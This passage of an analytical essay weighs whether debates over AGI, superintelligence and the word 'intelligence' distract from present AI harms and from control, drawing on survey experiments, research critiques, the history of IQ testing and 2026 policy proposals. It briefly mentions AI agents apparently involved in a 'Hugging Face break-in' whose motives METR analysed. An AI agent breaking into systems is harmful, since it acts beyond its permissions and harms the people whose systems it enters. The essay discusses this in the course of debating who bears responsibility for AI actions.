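Any of these could be true without the others. The critics also disagree about what deserves attention instead. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to think about how much power AI systems get. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that even talk of alignment is part of the distraction. He says it assumes superhuman AI will exist and treats a political problem as a technical one.

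### Public attention

O'Sullivan's essay, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, makes the first claim at length. When people debate whether a future machine might wipe out humanity, he says, they aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device sets her route and pace. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho similarly writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic dangers. But he goes on to explore the danger that human-level AGI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, so he needs the contested term "AGI" to describe the neglected problem.

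In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a reason to pay some attention to extinction, but it doesn't show whether doing so leaves less attention for other things.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three survey experiments in the first half of 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants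 then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third study wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, these ratings should have fallen.

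One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level about three would look significant even if none of the effects were real. After correction for the number of tests, the drop narrowly missed significance. In the larger third study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, well within what chance could produce.

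Hoes and Gilardi tested the effects of reading about existential risk. Nobody in their experiments read an argument about what AGI means or whether a chatbot understands anything. They also measured concern, which people can increase for two things at once, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between topics. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in using the experiments to declare the distraction claim simply untrue. The experiments are good evidence against a narrower claim, that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about bias or lost jobs soon afterwards.

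Talk of extinction may not even hold attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for a foundation, a think tank and a campaign agency, say that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They find that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's results, in which people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely.

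### The wrong goal for research

The claim about research is mostly about AGI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argue in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a bad overall aim because it makes six existing problems worse. They call these problems traps:

1. Illusion of consensus: researchers use the same word and assume they have the same goal.
2. Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes claims of progress hard to refute.
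3. Presuming value-neutrality: people present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
4. Goal lottery: luck or money decides which goals researchers adopt, whatever their merit.
5. Generality debt: developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for.
6. Normalized exclusion: the people a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have no say in its goals.

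The traps reinforce one another. Suppose a laboratory announces that its model has "imagination" because it linked an object in a picture with the wider scene. Without an agreed definition of imagination, nobody can say what result would have counted against the claim. Investors reward the laboratory anyway, other laboratories try to match its result, and nobody asks the illustrators who will have to use the model whether it helps them.

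Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific scientific, engineering and social goals. They also recommend pursuing many goals by many methods, for example by spreading computing power more evenly among them, and involving more communities and disciplines in choosing the goals.

The paper also considers the most obvious reply, that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better. Its main example is *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind that grades systems by depth and breadth, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work could avoid some of the traps. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that even careful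 researchers who use them will encourage hype. If the field must have one goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

Benefiting people is no more specific a goal than AGI. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot can claim to benefit its customers, while the people who worked there would disagree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that researchers already have ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic decisions can deal with conflicts between them. This is a reasonable answer, but it describes a method for choosing among goals, which people could also use to decide whether AGI is worth pursuing.

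Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with a different goal, also deny that they are only arguing about semantics. They write that semantics are "extremely important" when researchers define the aim of a whole field. But they still want a single aim, so their proposal would meet only part of the demands in the north-star paper.

Neither paper calls arguing about definitions a waste of time. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that people argue too little, because the illusion of consensus keeps them from discussing what they want AI for. They object to organising research around a word whose meaning people haven't agreed on.

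It is harder to show that the word "AGI" caused the research. Companies train general models partly because one model can serve many kinds of customer, a reason they would have had even if nobody had coined the word. General models have also produced results that specialists value, including this year's mathematical proofs. To show that AGI misdirected research, someone would need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to something better, and the north-star paper doesn't attempt that comparison.

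### A word for ranking people

Bender objects to "intelligence" itself. She writes that, when applied to humans, it is an ill-defined concept based on race science and on the idea that one number can represent a person's mental abilities. She cites *The Mismeasure of Man*, a 1981 history by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould.

Intelligence testing began in 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published a test to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Binet warned against treating the result as fixed. American psychologists soon put such tests to other uses. During the First World War, Robert Yerkes, who with another psychologist later called intelligence a group of poorly known functions, directed the testing of about 1.7 million army recruits. In one question, recruits had to say whether Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was a patent medicine,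 a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, which a recent immigrant might easily not know.

In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used the army results to argue that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were less intelligent than those from the north. Congress sharply restricted immigration from those regions the next year, though historians disagree about how much the tests influenced it. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had classified as "feeble-minded", and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century. Later researchers found mistakes in Gould's own account of a nineteenth-century skull collection, but officials did use supposed intelligence to decide who could have children.

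*Unsocial Intelligence* adds more recent criticisms. Teachers' expectations and stereotypes affect how different groups do on tests, and disability advocates object that standard tests ignore how people manage in their social surroundings. The paper compares intelligence to health and well-being, which also both describe and evaluate people.

The history is a good reason to be suspicious of a single scale, though it doesn't show that every measure of intelligence is unsound. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, but critics of intelligence tests use correlations too. When Altman and Brockman call perplexity an approximation of "model IQ", they bring back the idea Bender objects to. If a chart shows a machine passing the average person and then the expert, it ranks the people as well as the machine. A list of particular capabilities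 can avoid ranking people.

### Who gets the blame

O'Sullivan also thinks that talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid responsibility. Their leaders warn that AI could destroy humanity while they race to build it, and present themselves as the only people careful enough to be trusted with it. Once listeners accept this, questions about pay, bias and surveillance seem minor, and public oversight looks like a dangerous delay.

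A 2026 opinion article on the South African site ITWeb makes a similar argument with more ordinary questions: who approves a system, who checks its outputs and who answers for it when something goes wrong. Saying that an AI has "gone rogue" presents a failure of design or supervision as a machine acting alone, although people gave it its permissions and access. The article compares this with the fear of the "Y2K" bug, which some people described as an apocalypse although it was a fault that programmers could find and fix.

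Other writers apply this argument to individual words. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks less clear when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and released the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of blaming a crash on a self-driving car's "poor judgment" when the developers, the company or the operators are responsible.

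Saying that a machine did something needn't excuse the people responsible for it. People say that a dog attacked a child and still hold the owner responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR wrote about the agents' "motives", but California still sued OpenAI. That is only one case, though, and an unusually public one. A customer whose bank tells her that "the system" turned down her loan may never find out whom to complain to.

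Changing the vocabulary is also harder than it looks. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that many AI terms combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader, more human one (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, 2026). People who want to discuss control instead of intelligence constantly use two of their examples, "agent" and "alignment".

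### Experiments on wording

Critics of the wording assume that it changes what people think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms. One passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after the reading, everyone answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

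Across both technologies, the results favoured little or no effect of wording on twelve of thirteen outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the results favoured no effect on how much people blamed the developer, but were inconclusive on whether human-like wording made readers blame the AI more, which is close to what the critics fear.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks and came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. But the articles didn't seem to make people hold developers less responsible. The data on responsibility were about three times as likely if opinions hadn't changed as if they had. This evidence is weaker, partly because people judged different scenarios before and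 after reading.

A text's content therefore seems to matter more than its use of human-like words, at least within an hour. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie argue for more accurate wording in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*. They could answer that people pick up habits of speech from one another over years. A single reading session can't rule that out, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. In a 2025 study, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy also found no significant difference in blame or accountability when they called the AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable".

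The name of a system can have larger effects. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with mostly British participants. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. They rated "artificial intelligence" as less controllable and more like a person than a "computer program", and as more competent than an "algorithm" or an "automated system". The choice of term accounted for 14% of the variation in the controllability ratings.

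In the second experiment, 622 people read about a system, or a human manager, that assigned maintenance work in a factory or judged call-centre staff from recordings of their calls. Only the name of the system varied. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought it fairer. In the factory story, they trusted a human manager significantly more than "artificial intelligence", but not significantly more than a "computer program". But the effects weren't consistent. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for judging staff and the worst for assigning maintenance. Answers to a longer questionnaire about fair procedure showed no effect of the name.

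These results give limited support to people who call "AI" a marketing term. The name made the technology sound more powerful, but it didn't make people more willing to trust it. Langer and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, so the size of the effects may have changed. If "artificial intelligence" still sounds less controllable than "computer program", the name could lead people to give up on controlling something they could control.

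### "Not true intelligence"

The fourth claim is that the sceptics cause the distraction. The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked in about 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained that each time a program did something new, such as playing good draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. If people always change the standard for intelligence, they may fail to prepare for abilities that machines already have.

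Some doubts of this kind are reasonable. According to an article in Persuasion, it is hardly surprising that a model passed the bar exam, since the exam mostly tests recall, and lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. This is a fair criticism of the exam, but it would become an evasion if a model reliably drafted contracts and the critic still told law firms that nothing had changed because the model wasn't intelligent.

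Langer and colleagues' first experiment offers some indirect evidence. People judged how well the system would do thirteen tasks compared with a person, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Calling it a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence" changed the average answer by less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale. So the less impressive name didn't lower expectations, although the direct comparison with humans may have hidden a difference. A better test would be to give some people an argument that language models aren't really intelligent, then ask everyone what the models will be able to do in a year. If the argument lowered forecasts, it would be causing the complacency that Tesler and McCorduck's complaints suggest.

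### What the arguments have produced

Some arguments about definitions have produced useful work. Chollet's definition led to the ARC puzzles, and the argument over GPT-5.6 Sol's score showed how much the result depended on whether a model could keep its reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues turned a definition of AGI into ten scores, which showed that the models lacked long-term memory. People with different views of AI agreed on what to measure in that paper, whose 33 co-authors include Gary Marcus, who denies that AGI has arrived, and Yoshua Bengio, who warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

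Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say tests like ARC become one more high score for companies to chase, with extra publicity because the word "AGI" is attached. Some disputes don't produce a test at all. In 2023, Microsoft researchers announced "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model had done and argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. That kind of argument can go on indefinitely, because no further experiment on the model would settle it.

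Many of the demands for control in 2026 also came from people who take superintelligence seriously. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but not a general pause. Altman and Brockman followed with their limits on superintelligence.

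These company leaders talk about superintelligence and also ask for more control, so such talk doesn't always draw people away from control. O'Sullivan would probably reply that their calls for control let them write their own rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, and the ITWeb article raises the same concern. Strict rules could protect big companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. But a power to block training would apply to the big companies first, and whether a rule serves the public depends more on who enforces it than on who proposed it.

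The two sides also want some of the same things. The Persuasion article argues that fears of superintelligence drown out sober discussion, yet it calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. The ITWeb article asks regulators for independent testing and incident reports, and Amodei also asks for outside testing. The two sides could work together on a testing law without agreeing about superintelligence, though they might disagree about which dangers the testers should look for first.

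### How to measure a distraction

O'Sullivan's main evidence about governments is where they put their effort, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which reserved its strongest duties for large, capable models, and Britain's taskforce on extreme risks. But the order also covered civil rights, jobs and discrimination, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. Much of the EU's AI Act concerns present uses such as hiring and credit. O'Sullivan's kind of evidence can show that governments worked on future risks, but not that they would otherwise have done more about warehouses.

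Shares of funding would be better evidence, and a few figures suggest the opposite. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. These grants involve only one funder and one group, and the foundation might have given even more if the headlines had been about bias.

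Shares can also mislead. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about AI one year, 40 of them about present harms, and 300 the next, 90 of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the number of articles about present harms has more than doubled. A researcher measuring legislative debate time or grant money would also need the totals, and a comparison that suggests what would have happened without the talk of superintelligence.

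No published study appears to have tested whether arguments about what intelligence is take attention away from making AI beneficial and controllable. Such a study would have to separate articles about definitions from articles about catastrophe, which Hoes and Gilardi's headlines didn't do. The arguments probably distract few people directly. A philosopher who spends a month on the meaning of AGI would probably not have spent it building a monitor for AI agents. A larger effect would have to come from influence, for example if a legislature spent its only session on AI defining superintelligence and never funded inspectors. Researchers could look for this in committee records by counting the hours spent on each topic and checking which laws passed.
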